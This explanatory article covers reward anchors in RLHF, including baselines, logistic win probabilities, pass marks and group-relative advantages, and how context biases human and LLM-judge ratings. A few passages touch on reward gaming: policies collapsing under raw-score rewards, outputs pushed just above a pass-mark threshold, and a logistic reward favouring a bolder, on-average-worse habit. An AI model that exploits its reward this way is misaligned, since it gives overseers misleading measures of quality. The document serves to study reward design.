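# How the choice of reference anchor shapes what reward-trained models learn to produce

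## Rewards measured against a reference

In language model training, an anchor is the response, set of responses or score that developers compare a model's output with to compute its reward. The anchor can be a summary written by a person, an answer from an earlier version of the model, or seven other answers the model has just given to the same question. Developers use anchors because the quality of open-ended writing has no natural unit. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at defining it, and a comparison requires only recognition. Someone has to choose the anchor, however, and that choice can change what the model learns to write.

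### How a reward changes a model

The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response and answers by sampling from these probabilities. Training usually starts from a supervised model, which has already learned to imitate examples of good answers, and uses rewards to adjust its probabilities.

A reward is a number attached to a response. It can come from a judge, meaning a person or a model that scores a response or picks the better of two. Because people are slow, developers often train a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score any response. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had contractors rank outputs for 33,000 prompts, trained a reward model on the rankings, and used it to score the policy's answers to 31,000 prompts without human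 labels. Neither kind of scorer is exact. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and the reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose rankings were not in the training data about 70% of the time.

The reward then enters a policy-gradient update. The textbook RLHF Book gives its core in one line:

$$\Delta\theta \propto w\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

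Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The gradient is the direction to move the parameters to make $y$ more probable, and $w$ is a weight that depends on how good $y$ is. The update makes $y$ more probable if $w$ is positive and less probable if it is negative.

In the simplest version, $w$ is the reward itself. That works badly if every reward lies between 8 and 10, because the update then pushes up the probability of every response it samples, and good responses get only a slightly larger push than bad ones. So developers subtract a baseline, say 9, from the reward before the update. This makes the update less noisy, and its average stays the same as long as the baseline does not depend on the response.

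### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give each response $i$ a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and suppose that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Write each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, so that the score $r_i$ can be any number, and divide top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$. The chance that $i$ wins is then

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = r_i - r_j$$

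This S-shaped function of the score difference $d$ is the logistic function, written $\sigma(d)$. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that leads by one point wins 73% of comparisons, by two points 88%, and by four points 98%. To train a reward model, developers show it pairs in which a person has picked a winner and minimise $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the winner one point higher than the loser and 1.31 if it scores the winner one point lower.

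The formula assumes that one number per response explains everyone's choices. Halpern and colleagues point out that this treats disagreement between people as noise around a shared opinion. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* says that human preferences drift, are sometimes circular, and depend on context and framing, so an anchor may shift a rater's judgement before training begins.

Scores in this formula also have no natural zero, since adding 100 to every score leaves each predicted preference unchanged. Early work on training from human feedback had to choose a zero and used human writing to set it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. After training their reward model, they shifted its outputs so that the reference summaries, written by the people who wrote the posts, scored 0 on average. Ouyang and colleagues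 later did the same with answers their contractors had written, explaining that the loss does not change when all scores shift by the same amount.

*Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes this step as subtracting a baseline reward that comes from a fixed reference distribution, and ties it to the probability of beating the reference. The two earlier papers describe a simpler step that uses a single constant for the whole dataset. In those papers, a reward of 0 meant that a summary was about as good as human writing usually is, not that it matched the human summary of that particular post.

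### One summary, five kinds of anchor

Later methods bring the anchor much closer to the individual response. An invented example helps to keep them apart. Someone writes a long post: they lent their car to a flatmate, it came back with a dented door, the flatmate denies having done it, and they want to know whether to ask for the repair money. The anchor is a summary by a person, to which the reward model gives 0.5 points:

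"Flatmate dented my car and denies it. Should I make him pay?"

The policy writes four summaries.

- A: "I lent my flatmate my car; it came back with a £400 dent he says he didn't cause. How do I raise the repair bill without wrecking our friendship?"
- B: "My flatmate borrowed my car, returned it damaged and won't admit it. What should I do?"
- C: "Car came back dented after I lent it to my flatmate. Do I ask for money?"
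- D: "Flatmate dented my car and denies it. Should I make him move out?"

The table gives the reward each summary would earn under five different uses of an anchor. In the last column, the other summaries serve as the anchor instead of the human-written one.

| Summary | Score | Score minus anchor's | Chance of beating anchor | Pass mark at anchor's score | Share of anchor's words reused | Standing within the batch |
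|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | +2.5 | 0.92 | 1 | 5/12 | +1.4 |
| B | 1.5 | +1.0 | 0.73 | 1 | 7/12 | +0.2 |
| C | 1.0 | +0.5 | 0.62 | 1 | 6/12 | −0.2 |
| D | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.27 | 0 | 11/12 | −1.4 |

The reward can be the response's score minus the anchor's. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled several responses to each prompt from the supervised model and subtracted their average score from the score of the policy's response. The average is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it has the form of a baseline, which makes the gains they report in training a little puzzling. On prompts that test for harmlessness, human evaluators preferred the new model to one trained by the ordinary method in 32% of comparisons, preferred the ordinary one in 15%, and rated the rest as ties.

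When the anchor is **an opponent to beat**, the reward depends on whether the response wins against it, or on the probability that it does. In *Writing-RL* (2025), a language model judges each long piece of writing against a high-quality reference, and the policy earns a positive reward only if its text wins. Such judges tend to favour whichever text comes first, so the method deliberately handicaps the policy by always putting its text second.

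A reward model can replace the judge, which makes this use of an anchor closely related to subtraction. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the anchor's score and passes the result through the logistic function, giving $\sigma(r - r_{\text{anchor}})$. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the response beats the anchor. The logistic function preserves the order of the four summaries but changes the distances between them. A leads B by 1.5 points in score but by only 0.19 in probability.

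In the main training experiment, with a two-billion-parameter model, using the raw score as the reward led to collapse. After one pass through the data, and with a correction for length, the resulting policy won only 0.1% of comparisons with the model it had started from, while the policy trained on the chance of beating the anchor response won 71%. A good part of this benefit probably comes from keeping rewards within bounds rather than from the anchor, since rescaling rewards between the lowest and highest seen so far, with no anchor response, reached 67%. In a narrower comparison that isolated the effect of subtracting the anchor's score, bounded rewards worked better when that score was subtracted first.

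The opponent can also change during training, or there can be several opponents. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, describe a common set-up in which the opponent is the current policy's own most predictable answer, so the anchor improves as the policy does. One of their own methods compares each response with a small set of anchors, and the reward is the number it beats. Anchors scoring −1, 0.5 and 2 would give the four summaries rewards of 3, 2, 2 and 1, if the judge always preferred the higher score. *RankBuffer* (2026) similarly shows the judge the anchors in order from worst to best, and the judge decides where the new response belongs.

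**A pass mark** gives a reward of 1 if the response scores at least as high as the anchor and 0 otherwise. This scheme is inferred from related practice. The closest established example is the correctness reward in mathematics, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, without an anchor response. But any win-or-lose comparison with an anchor becomes a pass mark if the judge is consistent enough to always prefer the higher-scoring response. A, B and C then get the same reward, so training does not favour A over C.

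**A text to resemble.** A resemblance reward measures how similar the response is to the anchor, whereas the first three uses measure how good it is relative to the anchor. In the example, a simple count of reused words ranks A last and D first by a wide margin, even though D gets the writer's question wrong. Real measures are subtler. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) uses a language model to extract elements of content and style from a reference answer, then uses fixed rules to check the policy's response for them.

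The evidence on how well this works is mixed. Stiennon and colleagues found that when they selected summaries by ROUGE, a measure of shared words and phrases, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than when they selected by their reward model's scores. *BLEUBERI* (2025) reports that training on general instructions with BLEU, a word-overlap measure from machine translation, matched training on a reward model when the references came from the strongest models tried. The source of the references affected the result, which is a first sign that the anchor can matter to a trained policy.

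**The other responses in the batch.** No outside text is necessary. The policy answers the same prompt several times and each answer serves as part of the anchor for the rest. The most common form is the group-relative advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $s$ its standard deviation. The four scores average 1.25 with a standard deviation of 1.25, which gives the last column of the table. Summary C beats the human summary, yet the update pushes it down because the rest of the batch is better on average.

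A judge can also rank the batch directly. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) tests a version that compares every pair of responses to a prompt and rewards each response with its share of wins. A, B, C and D would get rewards of 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0, in equal steps, although A's score lead over B is three times B's lead over C. Eight responses need 28 comparisons this way, but only 16 if each is compared with two fixed anchors instead. Several methods of this kind existed by late 2026, and *MatrixReward* (2026) lists four rivals. In its fairly clean training comparison, the same procedure averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks when the judge compared responses with each other and 57.9 when the judge scored each one alone.

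### The other thing called a reference

Papers in this field also speak of a reference model, and it is easy to mistake for an anchor. The reference model is a frozen model, usually the supervised one that training started from, and a penalty holds the policy close to it. Stiennon and colleagues write the full reward as

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

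where $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised model and $\beta$ sets how strict the penalty is. On average over the policy's responses, the second term is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, hence the name KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, a summary that the policy has made ten times as probable as it was under the supervised model costs 0.23 points. Their reasons for including it were to keep the policy from settling on a single kind of answer, and to keep its outputs near the ones that the reward model had seen.

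The KL penalty depends on the probabilities that the policy and the supervised model assign to a summary, not on whether that summary is better than, or similar to, another one. A policy that learned to copy the human summary word for word could incur a large penalty if the supervised model would hardly ever have written it. The penalty is easy to confuse with an anchor because the same model is often used for both. Shen and colleagues, for example, sample their anchor responses from the supervised model and also penalise the policy for moving away from it. The KL penalty affects what the policy learns to produce whether or not there is an anchor.

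### What an anchor might do to a policy

In the earliest case, the anchor did not cap quality. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the smaller model that Stiennon and colleagues trained to the human-written ones 61% of the time. But those human-written summaries only set the zero point of the reward scale. When the anchor is an opponent, a response six points ahead wins 99.8% of comparisons, and one more point of quality adds less than 0.2 percentage points of reward. This is saturation, in which nearly every response wins or nearly every one loses, so the reward barely distinguishes them. The arithmetic does not show whether saturation stops a policy from improving in practice.

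A trained model might also pick up the anchor's style. Summary D shows how that could happen when the reward counts shared words. It is less clear whether something similar happens when a judge sees the anchor beside the response but is told to judge only quality.

Some anchors also create points where a small change in output brings a large change in reward. Under a pass mark, a summary whose score rises from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from no reward to full reward. Under the logistic version, the same step raises the reward by half a percentage point. Heavy training may push a policy's outputs to just above such a threshold and keep them there.

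All three possibilities are easy to deduce from the formulas but much harder to confirm, because few training experiments have changed only the anchor. Much of the other evidence comes from tests of model judges and studies of people who rate or learn with examples in front of them.

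## How anchors and context shift human ratings

A summary may get a higher mark from someone who has just read three bad ones than from someone who has just read three excellent ones. Psychologists call this a context effect, in which people judge the same item differently depending on the other items they see with it. Reward models learn from human judgements, so a context effect can end up in the reward. The evidence comes from experiments with people judging faces, recordings or documents, and more recently with language models acting as judges. None of these experiments trained a policy on the ratings.

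### Two theories of a shifting scale

The psychologist Harry Helson proposed that people judge an item by how far it lies from an internal reference point, the adaptation level. *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* explains that the average of the items in the context determines this point. *bayes4psy* describes an experiment based on this idea. Blindfolded participants held film canisters of different weights and described each one in words, from "very very light" to "very very heavy". One group judged five light canisters (45 to 85 grams) for ten rounds, then a medium set (95 to 135 grams). The light set averages 65 grams, so Helson's theory predicts that a 95-gram canister will feel heavy at first, even though it is the lightest in the new set. As the average gradually rises over the next rounds, the same canister should start to feel lighter.

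In this theory, the other answers in a set affect a rating only through the set's average. Suppose a rater sees an answer of quality 8 once with answers of quality 4, 5, 6 and 7, and once with answers of quality 2, 4, 6 and 10. Both sets average 6 with the 8 included, so the theory predicts that the rater will judge the 8 the same both times, even though it is the best answer only in the first set.

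Allen Parducci, whose experiments contradicted Helson's theory, proposed in the 1960s that people rely on two other things: where an item lies between the worst and the best, and how many items it outranks. His range-frequency theory, which *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?* applies to students' satisfaction with their courses, combines the two in a weighted average:

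$$J_i = w R_i + (1-w) F_i$$

$J_i$ is the judgement of item $i$, from 0 to 1. $R_i$ is the item's position in the range, which is its distance from the worst item divided by the distance from worst to best. $F_i$ is its rank, given as the share of the other items it outranks. The weight $w$ is usually near 0.5. It rises when the presentation draws attention to the best and worst items, and falls when it draws attention to how the items are spaced.

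Suppose a rater sees a response of quality 6 among responses of quality 1, 2, 3 and 10. With $w = 0.5$, the judgement is

$$0.5 \cdot \frac{6-1}{10-1} + 0.5 \cdot \frac{3}{4} = 0.65$$

When the other four responses have quality 1, 8, 9 and 10, the same response outranks only one of them, and its judgement falls to 0.40. The worst and best responses have not changed, so the whole drop comes from its lower rank. The table shows two more cases.

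| Qualities in the context | Response judged | Position in range | Rank | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 6, 10 | 6 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 1, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 6 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 1, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 8 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 1, 2, 3, 6, 20 | 6 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.51 |

In the last row, the best response has become twice as good and nothing else has changed. The 6 keeps its rank but drops from 0.65 to 0.51. Psychologists call the extreme items end anchors, because people use them to place everything in between. People can also imagine an end anchor. In a 1978 gambling experiment by Marsh and Parducci, players could win up to $200 but never lost more than $100. They rated the largest loss as only moderately dissatisfying, as if a $200 loss had been possible.

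Under the theory, the crowded context in the second row gets a higher average rating than the one in the first row, 0.57 against 0.44, even though the 6 is rated lower in it. *Being paid relatively well most of the time* similarly predicts that people whose wages mostly lie near the top of their range will be more satisfied on average. The paper also lists supporting studies of sweet drinks, tips and judgements of personality.

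### Pushed away or pulled closer

All these cases show contrast, in which people judge an item as further from its context than they otherwise would, so an item looks worse beside good ones. The opposite effect is assimilation, in which people judge an item as closer to its context than they otherwise would. In experiments that Herr, Sherman and Fazio published in 1983, moderate examples tended to produce assimilation, while extreme examples tended to produce contrast.

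The effect of an example also depends on how people use it. Schwarz and Bless (1992) reminded some people of politicians caught up in scandals, such as Richard Nixon, before asking about trust. The reminder lowered their trust in politicians in general but raised their trust in specific other politicians. The usual explanation is that people include Nixon when they judge politicians in general, but compare other individual politicians with him. A rater who has to compare a response with an anchor is also using it as a standard, so contrast, where the rating shifts away from the anchor, seems more likely.

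An anchor's effect on a rating can reverse depending on whether raters see it before the item or beside it. In a 1987 study by Wedell, Parducci and Geiselman, people rated an unattractive face lower after seeing attractive faces, but higher when it appeared beside an attractive face, whose own rating did not fall. If texts behave like faces, which is far from certain, a strong anchor could lower a weak response's rating when raters read the anchor first and raise it when both are on the same page. A visible reference can also cause reference-matching bias, where a judge marks a response down merely for differing from the reference.

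Earlier items also affect ratings in work that resembles labelling training data. Scholer and colleagues studied people who judge how relevant documents are to a search. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) report in *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* that these assessors scored documents higher after poor ones and lower after good ones. People's own previous decisions can also affect their later ones. Daniel Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) reported that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires tend to avoid long runs of the same verdict.

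Most people know the word anchoring from a different kind of experiment, on numerical estimates. In the 1970s Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 guessed 25% on average, and people who saw 65 guessed 45%. Their estimates shifted towards the number they had seen, although it had nothing to do with the question. Warning people about the effect does little to prevent it. A few later experiments with unmistakably random numbers found no anchoring, so part of the effect may depend on people suspecting that the number means something.

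When raters see an anchor together with its score, the score and the text can shift their ratings in opposite directions. Ratings tend to move towards the score, because it is a possible answer, and away from the quality of the text, because it is an example of what good or bad looks like. An excellent anchor marked 9 out of 10 could therefore raise the rating of a mediocre response through the score and lower it through the text. It is hard to predict from either line of research which effect would be stronger.

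### What listening tests found

Audio engineers have studied context effects in quality ratings for decades, and their standard test, MUSHRA (multi-stimulus test with hidden reference and anchors), includes anchors. Listeners rate a set of unlabelled versions of a recording from 0 to 100, and can play the original, labelled as the reference, for comparison. The unlabelled versions include a hidden copy of the original and two degraded anchors, one without the frequencies above 3.5 kHz and one without those above 7 kHz. The hidden copy exposes people who are not listening closely. The degraded anchors give all listeners the same bad and middling recordings to compare against, which should keep their use of the scale consistent.

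The score listeners give a recording depends partly on the other recordings in the test. Under range-equalising bias, listeners use most of the scale however similar the recordings are. Under stimulus-spacing bias, they spread their scores evenly even when most of the recordings are bunched at one end of the quality range.

Zieliński (2015), in *Is a Multi-Slider Interface Layout Responsible for a Stimulus Spacing Bias*, measured the spacing bias with 120 inexperienced listeners. He filtered one jazz-rock excerpt to different degrees to make two sets of eleven versions, one mostly good and one mostly bad. Six versions were in both sets, including the original and the two anchors. He excluded 21 unreliable listeners, 14 of whom had failed to spot the hidden original. Among the remaining listeners, the average score of the 7 kHz anchor still differed by 27.3 points between the sets. This was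 the largest difference for any shared version, even though the anchor was meant to steady the middle of the scale.

Range-frequency theory predicts a gap close to this number. The 7 kHz anchor outranked two of the ten other versions in the mostly good set and seven of ten in the mostly bad one. The best and worst versions were the same in both sets, so the anchor's position in the range did not change. With $w = 0.5$, the predicted gap is 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.25, or 25 points on a 100-point scale. A good reference and a bad anchor can fix the ends of a scale, but ratings in the middle still depend on the other versions in the test.

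Zieliński suspected that the screen layout contributed to the bias, since listeners could see all their sliders side by side and might have spaced them out for neatness. Showing one slider at a time did not reduce the bias. Listening experience may help a little. In tests with experienced listeners that he and three colleagues published in 2007, the spacing bias reached 22% of the scale and the range-equalising bias reached 13%.

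*On Some Biases Encountered in Modern Audio Quality Listening Tests* (Zielinski, Rumsey and Bech, 2008) reports larger errors, up to 40% of the scale, but attributes them to personal preferences, the look of the equipment, and listeners' expectations or mood. The 40% figure therefore doesn't estimate how much the other recordings in a test change a score.

Labeling the scale does not solve the problem either. In *Exploring stimulus spacing bias in MUSHRA listening tests*, Balyka and Zielinski (2025) had more than 120 inexperienced listeners rate two heavily skewed sets of recordings, on scales with and without quality labels. Stimulus spacing biased the ratings more than the labels did. In an earlier review, *On Some Biases Encountered in Modern Audio Quality Listening Tests (Part 2)*, Zielinski (2016) concluded that such ratings are inherently relative and advised against reading a score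 of, say, 80 as "good".

In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) studied how listeners rate speech when all of it is good. In an old test, listeners had rated 187 sources of speech, mostly synthetic voices, from 1 to 5. New listeners then rated only the top 93, 46, 23 or 11. Nobody had given any of the top 11 a 1 in the old test, but many listeners did in the new test, even though five of the 11 were recordings of real people. The voice that came last scored 1.28 points lower than it had in the old test.

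Some of that loss may be due to chance, since voices overrated in the old test were more likely to make the top 11. The new ratings of 1 are harder to explain that way. Listeners still gave high marks more often than low ones, so they kept some sense of absolute quality. The narrow test was also better at distinguishing the top voices, with statistically significant differences in 25 of the 55 pairs, compared with two in the old test.

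Ratings can therefore fall while quality stays the same or improves. Cooper and Yamagishi point to Tacotron 2, a speech synthesiser whose average rating was 4.53 in its original 2018 paper, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. The studies differ in many ways, including listeners and training data, but better competing systems plausibly explain part of the drop.

### Comparing two at a time

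Pairwise comparison seems to avoid these context effects, because the rater no longer has to place responses on a scale. In range-frequency theory, a set of two items always gets judgements of 1 and 0, however far apart the items are. If context stretches or compresses the scale without changing the order, the same response wins. But a single comparison doesn't show how much better the winner is, so developers have to infer that from how often one response beats another.

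For model judges, comparing responses can work better than scoring them one by one. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that scored responses individually gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs. When it had to choose between them, it nearly always preferred one, and it was right in 66% of cases where the true difference was small and 94% where it was large. However, comparison can also amplify a judge's biases, according to the same paper.

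One of these biases comes from the order in which answers appear. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four older families of open models compare pairs of answers in both orders. Swapping the answers reversed the verdict in 55.4% of cases. A judge choosing at random would reverse only half of its verdicts, so random noise cannot explain the result, and position must often have outweighed content.

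The Bradley-Terry formula gives each response a fixed strength, so the odds of people choosing A over B should not depend on what else is available. In practice, adding a third option can change those odds. Suppose A is accurate but stiff, and B reads well but contains a small error. Now add C, a decoy that reads better than A but no better than B, and contains a worse error than B does. C is clearly worse than B, but not clearly worse than A. In consumer-choice experiments published in 1982, Huber, Payne and Puto found that adding such a decoy increased the share of people who chose the option that was clearly better than it, which here is B.

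Near-copies can distort a choice as well. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), a pre-registered test of a commercial model that picks one option from a list, adds a reworded copy of one option to see which of two rules the model follows. Suppose A and B are equally strong, and B is copied. If every option has a fixed strength, each of the three wins a third of the time, so A wins less often only because B was copied. If the model treats B and its copy as one option, A still wins half the time, and B and its copy win a quarter each. Something similar could happen when a judge picks the best of a batch in which several responses are nearly identical.

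When a rater compares only two responses, no third response can act as a decoy. The rater can still remember the previous pair, though, and the order of the two responses can still affect the rating. Many training methods show the judge a whole batch or a ladder of anchors at once, which can include decoys and near-copies.

### Do model judges behave the same way?

Language-model judges also react to context, although not always as people do. The closest parallel is in relevance scoring, where *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) placed either excellent or irrelevant documents before the same fairly relevant ones, and the model scored the fairly relevant documents differently depending on which came first. Chen, Fang and colleagues repeated this design with GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models, and tried to reduce the effect by telling the judge to adopt a personality, such as high openness. The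 most helpful personality varied by model, and the researchers did not check whether the scores became more accurate.

Models may differ from umpires in how they treat their own earlier verdicts. In *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about code, comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions, 90% of which had received the same answer. Temkit reports that the models shifted towards the more common answer by about five percentage points, and by more on items where they were initially unsure. Five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty. There is some reason to doubt the reported direction, because the average bias score is negative, which under the paper's formula means a move away from the earlier answers.

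A visible score affects some models more than others. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), eight models rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a random "prior score", always below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings with this information than without it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ratings fell by 0.71 points on average and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points, while Llama 3.1 8B's ratings hardly changed.

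This only partly resembles Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment. With a true numerical anchor, a lower number should lead to a lower rating. On one summary, GPT-4.1 lowered its rating by about a quarter of a point for each point taken off the prior score. On one piece of creative writing, however, a prior score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. The model may have responded less to the number than to the information that an earlier judge had failed the text. No prior score was above the pass mark, so the experiment did not test whether a high one would raise ratings. On the summary, telling the model to ignore the earlier score did not reduce the total drop in its rating, and asking it to reason step by step made the drop larger.

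Context also matters when nobody supplies a score and the items are unrelated. To save money, developers often put many items into one prompt. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) gave five small open models the same 2,000 items in prompts of 25, then reshuffled the items into new prompts. Reshuffling changed 11–22% of pass-or-fail decisions on two tasks, spotting harmful comments and grading short answers. Trivial edits, such as rewording the instruction, changed 4–8%. In one case, a model graded a student's answer correct on its own, partly correct in two random prompts and correct again in a third, with high confidence each time. Four larger models changed 6–15% of their decisions.

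An accuracy check would have revealed little of this. The models separated good items from bad ones about as well in batches as they did one at a time, because some verdicts got better while others got worse. Pass marks also magnify small context effects on scores near the threshold. In Xie and Alanwar's model of the data, a context that accounts for 1% of the variation in scores flips 4.5% of decisions when the pass mark is at the median, and one that accounts for 10% flips 14.4%. The share of decisions flipped grows roughly with the square root of the share of variation due to context.

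Most of the instability came from the order of the items and the position of the judged item in the prompt. The choice of other items accounted for 11–22% of it. Judging each prompt in nine orders and taking the majority verdict still left more than half of the flips. The effect was much weaker on an easy task, star ratings for reviews, where only 3–4% of decisions changed. The experiment measures how much an item's verdict depends on the other items in the prompt, but not whether better items lower it, so it does not show that models follow Parducci's formula.

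The rating scale also affects ratings. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), switching between scales of 3, 5, 11 and 21 points moved 18.2% of texts into a different category. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) proposes, as a remedy, showing the judge an example with its score before each rating. The listening tests suggest that this could stabilize ratings on part of the scale, but the example is also context, so a different example may shift the ratings again.

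### When the context changes between batches

Context harms reward data mainly when ratings are compared across batches. This is an inference, because the experiments above measured only the ratings. If a rater ranks several responses to one prompt and the reward model learns only from pairs within that ranking, stretching or compressing the rating scale does no harm, because the order stays the same and the Bradley-Terry loss uses only the order. Order effects and decoys can still do harm because they change which response the rater prefers.

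Scores pooled from different batches are riskier. In the table above, a response of quality 6 gets 0.65 in a weak batch and a response of quality 8 gets 0.64 in a strong one. A reward model trained on both scores would learn that the worse response is slightly better. Such errors would largely average out if batches were random and each response had many ratings, but real batches are rarely random. A model that is good at recipes and bad at poems produces strong batches of recipes and weak batches of poems, so raters judge a decent recipe by a harsher standard than a decent poem.

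The same thing can happen over time as a policy improves, because each response is then rated alongside better ones. Under range-frequency theory, responses of quality 6, 7, 8, 11 and 15 get exactly the same ratings as responses of quality 1, 2, 3, 6 and 10, so improving every response by five points would not change the ratings. Cooper and Yamagishi's listeners did not adjust their ratings that much, but a developer who mixes old and new ratings would still underestimate the newer responses. If the newer responses also tend to be longer, a reward model trained on the mixed ratings could learn to score longer responses lower. People who learn from rewards have a related problem, since they tend to remember how an option compared with the others around it and not what it was worth.

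A developer can check for such drift by including some of the same responses in every batch and seeing whether their ratings change. One shared response is not enough, because the shift can vary along the scale. In Zieliński's test it was 27 points in the middle and close to zero at the ends, so a correction based on a very good or very bad response would have missed nearly all of the shift in the middle.

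## When a reference changes what the policy is trained towards

Even if judges scored every response perfectly, an anchor could still change what a policy learns through the way scores are converted into rewards. Subtracting the anchor's score from the response's score usually affects only how fast the policy learns. Other operations, such as putting the difference through a logistic function, can change which policy is optimal.

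### Why subtraction usually leaves the target alone

Suppose a developer subtracts a number $b(x)$ from the reward, and this number depends on the prompt $x$ but not on the response $y$. On average, this changes the update by $-b(x)$ times the mean of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. That mean is zero:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

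The first step holds because the gradient of $\log \pi$ is the gradient of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$. The second holds because probabilities always sum to 1. An update that would raise every response equally cancels out, since one response can gain probability only if others lose it.

Subtracting $b(x)$ from the reward leaves the best policy unchanged even with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, because it lowers every policy's average reward by exactly $b(x)$ and doesn't affect the penalty. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) note in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* that all the rewards for a prompt can likewise be shifted by the same amount without changing how well they fit preference data.

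Subtracting a reference can still make a big difference to how fast the policy learns. Suppose response A scores 10, response B scores 8, and the policy picks each half the time. If $\theta$ is the log-odds of picking A, then $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The table shows the update from a single sample.

| Number subtracted | Update if A comes up | Update if B comes up | Average |
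|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | −4 | +0.5 |
| 9 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 100 | −45 | +46 | +0.5 |

If we subtract 9, a single sample gives exactly the right update. If we subtract nothing, it takes 81 samples to bring the noise down to the size of the signal, and if we subtract 100, it takes 8,281. An anchor that scores close to the policy's own average is therefore useful even though it doesn't affect the target.

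The argument holds only if the developer chooses the anchor without regard to the response. Drawing an anchor at random for each response meets this condition, but picking one because it resembles the response makes the number subtracted depend on $y$. The mean of a group also depends on $y$, because it includes the response itself, but this only makes the update slightly smaller. Subtracting the mean of all $M$ responses gives $(M-1)/M$ times what subtracting the mean of the others would give. Fu and colleagues describe a method by Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) that leaves the response out of its own baseline.

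In methods that subtract the group's mean, subtracting an anchor's score first has no effect, even on noise. If every score in a group drops by 0.5, the mean drops by 0.5 too, so each score's difference from the mean stays the same.

Evidence from training with subtraction alone is mixed. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to be helpful and found that subtracting a reference score for each prompt did not change its performance. Shen and colleagues reported gains, but since the target was the same, these probably came from steadier training.

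### A cautious habit and a bold one

Passing the difference through the logistic function makes the reward $\sigma(r - r_{\text{anchor}})$, which still increases with the score. The highest-scoring response therefore remains optimal if every response has a known score, the policy can choose freely for each prompt, and there is no penalty. The same is true of any strictly increasing transformation.

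If any of those three conditions fails, the optimum can change. The quality of the policy's answer may be uncertain in advance. Prompts may share parameters, so that a better answer to one means a worse answer to another. Or a penalty may make the optimum a trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model.

Uncertainty is the easiest case to work through. Suppose a policy has two habits when people ask when an obscure event took place. The cautious habit is to name the right decade, which always scores 1. The bold habit is to name an exact date, which scores 3 with probability 0.4 and −1 otherwise, for an average of 0.6. The table gives the expected probability of beating the anchor.

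| Anchor's score | Cautious habit | Bold habit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

Once the anchor's score rises above about 1.5, the bold habit earns more than the cautious one, although it is still worse on average. If the developer only subtracted the anchor's score, the cautious habit would lead by 0.4 points with any anchor.

The reversal comes from the way the logistic curve bends. With the anchor at 0, a correct date earns 0.22 more than a decade, and a wrong date earns 0.46 less. With the anchor at 3, a correct date earns 0.38 more and a wrong one only 0.10 less, because both the decade and the wrong date were almost certain to lose to the anchor anyway. More generally, between two habits with the same mean score, the logistic reward favours the steadier one if all the scores lie above the anchor and the more variable one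 if they all lie below it.

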